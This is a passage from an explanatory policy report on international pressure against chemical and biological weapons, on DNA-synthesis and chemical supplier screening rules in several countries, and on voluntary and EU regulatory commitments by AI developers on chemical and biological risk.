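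Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's own figures, in which the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They caution that nobody knows how much money laundering there is, so better rules may not mean less crime. The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, gave a reason for doubt in October 2026 when he said that assessors had rated 84% of outcomes in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness (ANI's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

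### Syria: joining under threat

Syria stayed out of the CWC until 2013. On 21 August that year, rockets carrying sarin hit the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia brokered an alternative, and Syria joined the treaty on 14 October. By the following summer, ships had carried away about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

No trade penalty has removed as many weapons as quickly as Syria's chemical disarmament did, but President Assad's government kept part of its arsenal and went on using chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and Russia denied that Assad's forces had used these weapons. AP (2026) reports that Assad's government declared 26 locations,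 while the OPCW had reason to suspect another 100.

In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state. The suspension had no visible effect on Assad, who stayed in power until he lost the war in December 2024. His successors opened the undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden bombs and rockets.

The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. The decision had 67 state sponsors and passed by consensus, which is rare for decisions on Syria (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November they found what was probably production or weapons equipment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية»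 تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first missile on 26 November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

The threat of force led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up most of its declared stockpile. But Assad's government didn't declare its weapons honestly, because it had joined to avoid an attack and could keep some weapons once the danger had passed. The new government wants foreign investment and normal relations with the West, so it benefits if other states believe its declarations. Restoring Syria's vote required no sacrifice from other members and gave the new government a concrete benefit from cooperating.

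### North Korea

North Korea has faced almost every kind of pressure described here. CWC members cannot legally sell it Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, the FATF has blacklisted it, and the Security Council has sanctioned it since 2006. It still has nuclear weapons and, according to South Korean estimates, thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. In 2017, assassins used the nerve agent VX to kill its leader's half-brother in a Malaysian airport, and the US government held North Korea responsible.

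The pressure failed partly because other countries had little left to take away. North Korea does most of its trade with China, which enforces sanctions unevenly, and it also earns money by stealing cryptocurrency. Its leaders regard their weapons as protection against being overthrown, which they value more than any trade benefit. They also have little reason to believe that other countries would end the sanctions if North Korea disarmed. Enforcement weakened further in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The pressure may still have slowed the weapons programmes or made them more expensive, but it hasn't persuaded the government to give them up.

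But North Korea has been a member of the BWC since 1987, and the US government believes it has a biological weapons programme. Getting a state to sign a treaty achieves very little if the state is determined to have the weapons and nobody can verify compliance.

### Would the same pressure work for AI?

Pressure worked best where members controlled something that outsiders needed to buy and could not easily get elsewhere. It also helped if penalties were easy to impose and a state that changed its mind had a known way back in. The goods that matter for AI and biology meet these conditions to very different degrees.

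| Good | Can members control it? | Where else could an outsider go? | Cost to members of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Not after release | Anyone with a copy | Little, but also little effect |
| Advanced chips | Largely, despite smuggling | Few alternatives, though China is building its own | Lost sales and possible retaliation |
| Cloud services | Yes, because the provider can close an account | Providers in non-member countries | Lost customers |
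| Laboratory supplies | Partly, because many items are generic | Many manufacturers, including Chinese ones | Harm to hospitals and outbreak monitoring abroad |

Chips look most like CFCs, because only a few countries make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them. But a chip embargo is a poor match for the biological risk, since it could hold back a country's whole AI industry without stopping the one small biological design tool that worried other countries. It might persuade a government that wants a large AI industry to regulate biology too, but it would barely affect a government without that ambition.

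Laboratory supplies are most closely linked to the danger, and the Australia Group has decades of experience controlling them. But a poor country that lost access to DNA synthesis or diagnostic equipment would be worse at spotting an epidemic, which could then spread to members.

A state that reforms can regain its chip shipments and cloud accounts within weeks, but its government cannot undo an earlier decision to let a company publish a dangerous open-weight model. For models, the terms for readmitting a state can therefore cover only future releases, and penalties would have to discourage a government from allowing the first release.

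### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for using trade in this way. They want an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards, then judge whether each government has put them into law and can enforce them. The organisation would have no power to punish, but its members would pass laws barring imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Members could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

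The idea comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign governments hold their airlines to them. If a government doesn't, the FAA can keep that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

A country might have five AI companies, four of which sell drug-design services abroad, while the fifth gives away a biological tool it has never tested. If other countries penalised companies one at a time, the fifth would lose nothing, because it sells nothing. Under the proposal, the whole country would lose its certificate, so the other four companies would have a strong reason to press their government to act. But those four careful companies might lose their customers because of a fifth they don't control.

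The proposal also addresses the temptation to leave enforcement to others. It could require each state to write the trade ban into its own law before getting a certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an outsider would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this version needs more political will at the start. It could also unravel if one or two large markets left.

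To earn a certificate, a government might have to license models trained with more than a set amount of computing (10<sup>24</sup> operations, in their example), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A computing threshold would miss small biological models, so a biosecurity version would have to base licences on what a model can do or what data it was trained on.

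The import rule has also become harder to apply. In 2023 a customs officer might have been able to identify goods whose supply chains included AI. Companies now use AI for design, software and all kinds of office work, so the rule, read literally, would cover most manufactured products. A narrower rule could apply to AI-designed proteins and drugs, where regulators already ask how a company developed the product.

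Trager and colleagues left out military AI because they expected agreement there to be slower. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that governments often don't publish the rules for those fields. A certified country could therefore regulate its companies well while running a secret weapons programme. Certification is suited to preventing carelessness, but the weapons treaties would still have to deal with governments that want such weapons.

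To show that the approach can work, the proposal cites a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers. But better engines, radar and training would have prevented many accidents without any threat to market access. The FATF is probably a better comparison, because it also judges governments and relies on others to act on its judgement.

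### Poor states

The main objection is that certification would punish countries for being poor. A government with no AI regulator would fail the test even if it was sincere. This concern is real, since most CWC members without basic laws were surely not hiding weapons. The FATF's lists also include many countries that are not among the roughly 40 members who draw them up.

One reply is to phase in the deadlines, as the Montreal Protocol did, but delay is riskier in biology than it was for ozone. A country that made CFCs for ten more years did harm in proportion to the amount it made, whereas one that leaves its DNA suppliers unsupervised for that long offers an attacker a supplier for the whole period. It would be safer to set early deadlines for the few measures that close such gaps and later ones for everything else.

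Technical help can shorten the delay. Under the proposal, the new organisation would inspect companies for any government that asked, so a small state would not have to build its own agency, though it would still have to punish violations itself. ICAO offers a precedent. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found problems, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site. The FATF agreed in October 2026 to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to ANI's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

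Observer status is the easiest concession for members to make. An observer could attend meetings, comment on draft standards and receive training while it wrote its laws. If it also received restricted equipment, it would have less reason to finish those laws, so members might reserve the equipment for certified states. Observer status could also give Taiwan a way to take part. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but ICAO does not admit it. It takes part in the FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific under the name Chinese Taipei.

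These replies answer the objection for states that want to comply. They may also help identify states that do not, because a government that turns down money, training and extra time probably has some reason besides weak capacity.

### Rival blocs and retaliation

A certification system led by the United States could prompt China to set up its own. Countries would then choose one system or join both, and each bloc might lower its standards to attract them. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the biggest CFC producers were on the same side, whereas the two biggest AI producers are rivals.

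Trager and colleagues propose reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. They also accept that a small group may have to start alone, which would make it less legitimate to everyone else. If two blocs formed, they could still recognise each other's certificates for a few narrow measures that neither has a strong reason to oppose, such as checks on DNA orders.

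Retaliation is harder to deal with. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. Within weeks, both governments had suspended their measures. A large state can do enough economic damage in response to a penalty that the other side withdraws it.

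Trager and colleagues argue that import and export bans on AI would be lawful under international trade law, because the main trade agreements allow measures that protect life, health or essential security, provided that they do not discriminate arbitrarily. That would help members defend themselves in a legal dispute, but an angry trading partner could still retaliate with lawful measures of its own.

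Members can reduce the danger by withholding only goods that are themselves risky, such as DNA synthesis equipment or access to the most capable biological AI models. The target would lose less, so it would have less reason to join but also less reason to retaliate. Even if it never joined, its laboratories would find those goods harder to get.

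## Can supplier screening work if some DNA and chemical suppliers refuse it?

A supplier of synthetic DNA can see from an order what the buyer may be planning to make. Few other sellers of laboratory goods can, since an order for pipettes or petri dishes reveals almost nothing about its purpose. Screening DNA orders is therefore one of the most developed safeguards in biology, but many suppliers don't do it.

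Roughly 200 companies worldwide sell DNA long enough to form a gene, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote this strategy for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They and their research partners compared DNA sales with more than 200 other points where a control might stop an attacker and found none as promising. Sentinel Bio isn't neutral, because it funds much of the work it recommends, but the comparison explains why governments have started with DNA suppliers.

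### How a supplier screens an order

Screening has four parts. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It checks that the customer is a real person with a plausible reason to want the material, for example by looking at their employer, their publications and sanctions lists. It keeps a record of the order. If a member of staff reviews the order and still has doubts, the supplier holds it and tells the authorities.

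An order flagged by screening may still be legitimate, because vaccine developers need dangerous sequences too. Some flagged sequences also turn out to be harmless. Under US rules issued in 2024, suppliers could exempt sequences that came from a listed organism but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

The sequence check costs very little because free software exists, but customer checks cost more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a human check adds 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check adds less than 2%.

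Even a small cost can deter a supplier from screening when it gets almost nothing in return. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it. Suppliers are therefore tempted to free-ride, as states are.

### Two decades of voluntary checks

In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. Private groups responded before governments did and had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members check sequences and customers under a common protocol. It now has members in the United States, Europe, Britain and China.

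Other organisations have tried to make the checks more uniform. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, a standard for synthetic genes that includes screening. It binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, offers suppliers a free, open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism. IBBIS and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit, are also drafting a minimum standard for checking customers.

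Suppliers still disagree about which sequences to flag. They have asked governments for a detailed list for nearly 20 years, but according to IFP, no government had provided an adequate one by June 2026. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences. Without a shared list, more cautious suppliers are at a disadvantage because they lose legitimate customers when they flag too much.

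Screening tools also need regular maintenance. AI-designed sequences can make list-based checks less reliable, and screening companies have been updating their software in response. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that somebody has to fund these updates permanently and confirm that suppliers install them. It suggests that India could provide the service cheaply to laboratories in poorer countries, as it has done with digital identity and payments.

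Voluntary screening is now widespread, but its quality is hard to judge. IFP cites a 2025 study in which many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed the study's methods. IFP's authors reply that several unpublished studies, including one they worked on, support the general finding. Keeping such studies secret is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking this claim.

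### Why 80% coverage is not 80% protection

In 2017 the IGSC estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The figure is old, and it measures capacity, not the share of suppliers that screen. If 20 large companies out of 200 had 80% of the capacity and were the only ones to screen, 90% of suppliers would still not be screening.

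Protection also depends on what a malicious buyer knows and on what happens after a refusal. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that the buyer eventually gets the material in three situations, assuming that suppliers who screen stop 90% of dangerous orders. In the first, the buyer picks a supplier at random and orders once. In the second, the buyer tries again after each refusal, but half of all refusals end the attempt because the police intervene or the buyer gives up. In the third, the buyer also knows which suppliers do not screen.

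| Share of suppliers that screen | One order | Repeated orders, half of refusals final | Buyer knows who does not screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

At 80% coverage, the protection is 72%, 56% or zero. If refused orders had no consequences, a buyer who kept trying would eventually succeed at any level of coverage. Reporting and record-keeping therefore matter as much as refusing the order.

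IFP rejects the weakest-link view of DNA suppliers for this reason. It built a more detailed model with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist, in which patchy screening achieves almost nothing but protection improves quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen. IFP's target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, though it does not claim that 80% is a threshold.

Partial supplier screening has been compared to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. But car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk per theft adds up, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once. The analogy supports the claim that uncertainty deters people, but it is weak evidence about how many suppliers need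 to screen.

Uncertainty about which suppliers screen is also hard to preserve. IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because the omissions suggest which ones may not. But if scientists are required to buy only from approved suppliers, they need to know which suppliers those are. Some doubt remains, since a supplier missing from the list might still screen. A law that covers every supplier in a country avoids most of the problem, because a buyer has to assume that any of them may screen.

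A few such laws could make a large difference because the market is concentrated. About 33% of gene-length suppliers are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so laws in all three would cover roughly 70%. Laws in the United States and the EU alone would cover 36%, which is below the range where IFP's model shows much benefit, although voluntary screening elsewhere would increase coverage.

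### AI companies ask for a law

In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for US legislation to make screening mandatory. Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records, because people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that somebody could trace it. They asked Congress to act in its current session and to replace conflicting laws with one national standard.

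These AI companies rarely agree on a regulation, but the duty they asked for would fall mainly on another industry. The DNA manufacturers' support is more significant. Those that already screen would gain from a law that made their competitors pay for screening too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts this industry support among the reasons for the issue's momentum in Washington, but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

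### The US policy of November 2026

The US government had already tried to promote screening through its research funding. A framework issued in April 2024 required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened, but it let suppliers vouch for their own screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months late, and in the meantime companies didn't know what to prepare for. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) complained that October that a stricter stage of the old framework was days away and the promised guidance had still not appeared.

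On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from a certified "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

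The same purchasing rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A certified machine must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening systems itself, so screening will no longer depend on suppliers' own word, as it did under the old framework. Operators of verified systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose funding immediately and be excluded from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

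| Buyer or supplier | Does the policy apply? |
|---|---|
| University laboratory with a federal life-science grant | Yes, it must buy from certified suppliers |
| US company or individual using private money | No |
| Foreign supplier that sells to US grantees | Yes, it needs certification to keep those customers |
| US supplier with only private customers | No |
| Foreign supplier with no US customers | No |

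Suppliers with both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone. The policy encourages this but, according to NTI, contains nothing to enforce it. The effect can also cross borders. Even under the 2024 framework, IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins expects access to the US market to spread screening without diplomacy. But this will only work with suppliers that want American customers, and those that refuse to screen probably have fewer of them.

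The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. Three experts gave it qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but found some of its key wording vague and regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and only to newly sold machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace older machines, but they don't have to.

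Funding is another weakness. Endy said that NIST had a lot to do in little time, with no guarantee of funding, and Esvelt expected biosafety officers to have much more work. Gronvall regards screening as one tool among many and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which also help against natural outbreaks.

A future president could also revise or withdraw the policy. Congress could make it permanent and extend it to private buyers. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine this bill with the House version early in 2027 and to cover resellers, machine manufacturers and sales to foreign customers. Bills lapse when a new Congress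 begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Other countries' rules

Governments elsewhere are moving in the same direction, at different speeds.

| Place | Rule or proposal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mandatory screening as part of the Biotech Act | Proposed by the European Commission |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance for suppliers and users | Voluntary, with a mandate as a stated priority |
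| New Zealand | Screening requirements | Bill introduced |
| China | Registration of purchases of listed equipment and biological agents | In force since 2021, with no general duty to check DNA sequences |

The EU approach would go further than the US policy if it covered private buyers as well as publicly funded ones. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) calls the European bill "must-pass", and IFP notes that the rest of it mostly removes regulation. Screening may therefore become law as part of a package that industry wants for other reasons.

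Britain has had DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* since 2024. IFP cites an estimate that a screening mandate would return £3.50 in avoided harm for every £1 spent, or about £150 million a year over 20 years. That estimate depends on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop. Nobody can measure either, but the costs are low and much better known.

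China's Biosecurity Law regulates buyers more than suppliers. Buyers must register purchases of listed equipment and special biological agents, and private individuals may not buy them. Leading Chinese DNA suppliers screen voluntarily, and experts from China and the United States have jointly supported making screening compulsory. China has a third of the world's suppliers, so it could raise global screening coverage more than any other country.

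American purchasing law could make Chinese suppliers less willing to cooperate on screening. The BIOSECURE Act, signed in December 2025, bars US agencies and recipients of federal funds from using certain equipment and services from "biotechnology companies of concern" (K&L Gates, *BIOSECURE Act*, 2026). The government chooses these companies on national security grounds, whether or not they screen. The first list is due by 18 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). A Chinese supplier that expects to be on it gains nothing with federally funded American buyers by paying to have its screening certified.

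### Australia and the refusal of imports

A foreign supplier with no affected customers can ignore most of these rules. In May 2026, more than 120 people in Australia, including biosecurity and AI experts and members of parliament, asked the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, to act more directly by blocking imports of synthetic DNA and RNA from any supplier that does not check both sequences and customers.

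In the letter, released by Australia's industry department (DISR, 2026), the signatories tell Agriculture Minister Collins that Australia has one of the world's most rigorous biosecurity systems and is "well-placed to close" a new gap, which exists because Australians can order custom DNA from overseas. She would not need a new law, according to the organisers' press release, *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (EIN Presswire, 2026), because the Biosecurity Act 2015 already allows the Director of Biosecurity to attach conditions to import permits. The signatories also ask her to run background checks on higher-risk applicants before permits are issued.

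Much of the system needed to make screening a condition of import permits already exists. *Importing nucleic acid*, from Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, states that importers need a permit for synthetic DNA that matches sequences from microorganisms and infectious agents, but usually not for DNA that matches plants or animals. A screening condition would therefore cover the orders that matter most and exempt many routine ones.

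Australia could also impose it with little disruption. Large suppliers such as Twist Bioscience, IDT and GenScript already screen, so most scientists could keep buying as before.

Whether a country can persuade a supplier to screen by making it a condition of sale depends on how much the supplier earns there. Suppose that screening would reduce a company's profits by 2% and that Australian customers bring in 1% of them. The company would earn more by leaving Australia than by screening. If a group of countries that together bring in 40% of its profits set the same condition, it would earn more by screening. The condition should cover all of a supplier's orders. Otherwise, the company could screen only orders from the countries that require it, and the rest of the world would be no safer.

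An import rule has to rely on paperwork, such as a certificate from an auditor the importing country trusts, because customs officers could not enforce it by inspecting parcels. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that even US border agents, who can seize suspicious biological material, have no standard procedure for identifying it. Countries could use NIST's verification or audits against the ISO standard instead of each building its own scheme.

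Collins does not appear to have published a reply. Her department and the Department of Home Affairs co-chair SYNAPSE, a government group on AI and synthetic biology, so officials are at least working on the problem. If Australia did act, the results would help show whether a mid-sized market can change how foreign suppliers behave.

### Chemicals are harder to screen

A supplier can learn less from an order for a chemical than from an order for DNA. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into dyes, plastics or pesticides, so the amount, the customer and the stated use matter more than the product itself. There are also far more chemical suppliers than the 200 or so companies that sell genes, so getting 80% of them to screen orders would be a much bigger task.

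Governments have controlled the ingredients of chemical weapons for longer than they have controlled synthetic DNA, and they rely less on suppliers volunteering to screen. The CWC's schedules and the Australia Group's lists cover many of these ingredients in international trade. An EU regulation on explosives ingredients shows how governments can also require checks on customers inside a country. Since 2021 it has banned sales of the most dangerous ingredients to unlicensed members of the public. Sellers must also verify that business customers have a genuine trade and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A similar duty for the ingredients of chemical weapons would cover domestic sales, which export licences do not.

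The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking offers a way to deal with careless exporters. An importing government can ask to be notified before certain drug ingredients are shipped, and can object if the buyer appears to be fake. This can work even if the supplier is careless, as long as the exporting country's government cooperates. Almost every country belongs to the convention, including many that distrust the Australia Group.

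Custom chemical manufacturers, which make molecules to a client's specification, need a different check. The work is often for drug research, and clients may have good commercial reasons to keep their purpose secret. A manufacturer can compare the molecule with the CWC's schedules, but the treaty's ban depends on purpose, so a responsible company also needs a chemist to consider what the molecule could do and someone to ask why the client wants it. Custom chemistry has no widely known counterpart to the IGSC, whose protocol gives DNA suppliers a standard reason to ask awkward questions without seeming to accuse the client.

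### Laboratories that work for distant customers

A laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers buys the materials itself, so it may be the only business that knows both who the customer is and what the whole experiment involves. The US policy of November 2026 regulates the purchase of DNA and synthesisers, but NTI's account of it doesn't mention any requirement for these laboratories to check their customers. The OPCW's working group on AI has only suggested such checks.

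Screening by cloud laboratories may be easier to organise than screening by chemical suppliers, since RAND counted only 15 cloud-laboratory operators, less than a tenth of the number of gene suppliers. If most of those operators agreed on common checks now, newcomers would enter a market where customers already expected to identify themselves. There are many more ordinary contract research companies, which use human staff to run experiments for clients, and they would take longer to bring in.

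In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) announce that Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on both kinds of company, and on suppliers of live pathogens and other biological materials. They still expect to get DNA screening into general use, but say they would put their effort elsewhere if it became less robust than they had hoped, which they think could happen. Their caution is a good reason for governments not to rely on DNA suppliers alone, because they are the field's main advocates.

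Repeated identity checks could become a nuisance for honest researchers. IFP proposes a shared credential, which would let a scientist prove her identity and affiliation once for several DNA suppliers and AI companies. Chemical suppliers and remote laboratories could accept it too. Suppliers that joined would have cheaper checks and easier access to verified customers, which would give them a reason to take part. But the credential would also create a sensitive record of who is working on what, and foreign scientists might not want an American organisation to hold it.

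Even a careful laboratory needs somewhere to report its concerns. If it turns away a customer in another country, its own police may have no power over that person, and the customer's government may never hear of the request. The new US policy sends reports to American authorities. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass such warnings to law enforcement. For customers abroad, governments would have to agree on who receives a warning and what they may do with it.

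## How can AI developers that refuse be brought under common rules?

Governments can pressure DNA suppliers through their customers. AI developers are more varied. Some earn billions from their models, some give them away, and some are university teams with nothing to sell, so a rule that works on one developer may have no effect on another.

The United States has most of the leading AI developers but no federal law that gives a regulator broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. American developers' commitments on chemical and biological risk are therefore mostly voluntary. The European Union is the main exception to this reliance on voluntary commitments, and its AI Act is the best test so far of whether a government can bind a company that refuses to sign them.

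### What developers have promised

| Promise | Who signed or joined | Who did not | What they owe | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral (France) and Zhipu (China) | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish limits for severe risks, and do not develop or release a model that would exceed them | Nobody with power to act |
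| Frontier Model Forum, founded 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta | The Chinese developers | Work on common tests and share warnings | The members themselves |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu | Foreign developers | Test models for dangerous behaviour and keep a safety team | An industry alliance, with no known penalties |
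| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft and every foreign developer | Monitor models for risks that include biological and chemical ones | An auditor that each company hires |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a promise to stop. But each company sets its own limits, so it can keep its promise by setting generous ones. Signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their limits, and some missed the deadline without penalty. Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause shows how competition can weaken such promises even at a company that took them seriously.

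Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in their safeguards and about worrying capabilities. This is useful in biology because a method that defeats one company's filter may defeat another's. However, developers outside the forum don't get these warnings.

The Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul ones on testing but set no level of risk at which a company must stop. Zhipu signed both. DeepSeek signed only the Chinese ones, so its absence from a Western list doesn't mean it rejects every safety promise.

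The White House accord, the newest of these promises, commits companies to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team must make sure that the monitoring works, an outside auditor must assess it independently, and a committee of the company's board must oversee both. On 3 December, the White House announced that companies had agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

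Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after testing for different dangers. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

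An earlier set of American promises, made to President Biden, also had no penalties, and 16 companies had joined it by July 2024 (White House, 2024). Companies have since written longer frameworks. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI also offers up to $50,000 to people who find a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Reward programmes like this can find weaknesses, but only at companies that choose to run them.

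Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Microsoft has signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, while Meta signed the accord but refused the EU code. Meta may object less to testing than to a regulator that can enforce the details. It may also object to the code's copyright provisions, since the accord's four commitments don't cover copyright.

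### The EU's code and the law behind it

The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents among these harms. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a model.

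The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with weapons. That chapter requires a company to consider whether its model would make it significantly easier for malicious people to develop or use chemical and biological weapons, or would increase the harm they could do, which is close to the idea of uplift. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office. As in the Seoul commitments, the company chooses its own limits, but under the code it must justify them to a regulator.

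In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were still not on the list. The list has shrunk from the 26 early signatories that Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported in August 2025, but none of the largest signatories has left.

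xAI had still signed only the safety and security chapter, as it announced in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code and the Act would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules overreach. Meta had complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act.

xAI's partial signature is a small argument for Barrett's advice to divide a problem into separate agreements. If the code had been a single text, a dispute over copyright could have cost the EU xAI's signature on biological risk as well. Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone too, but didn't, so copyright cannot be its only objection.

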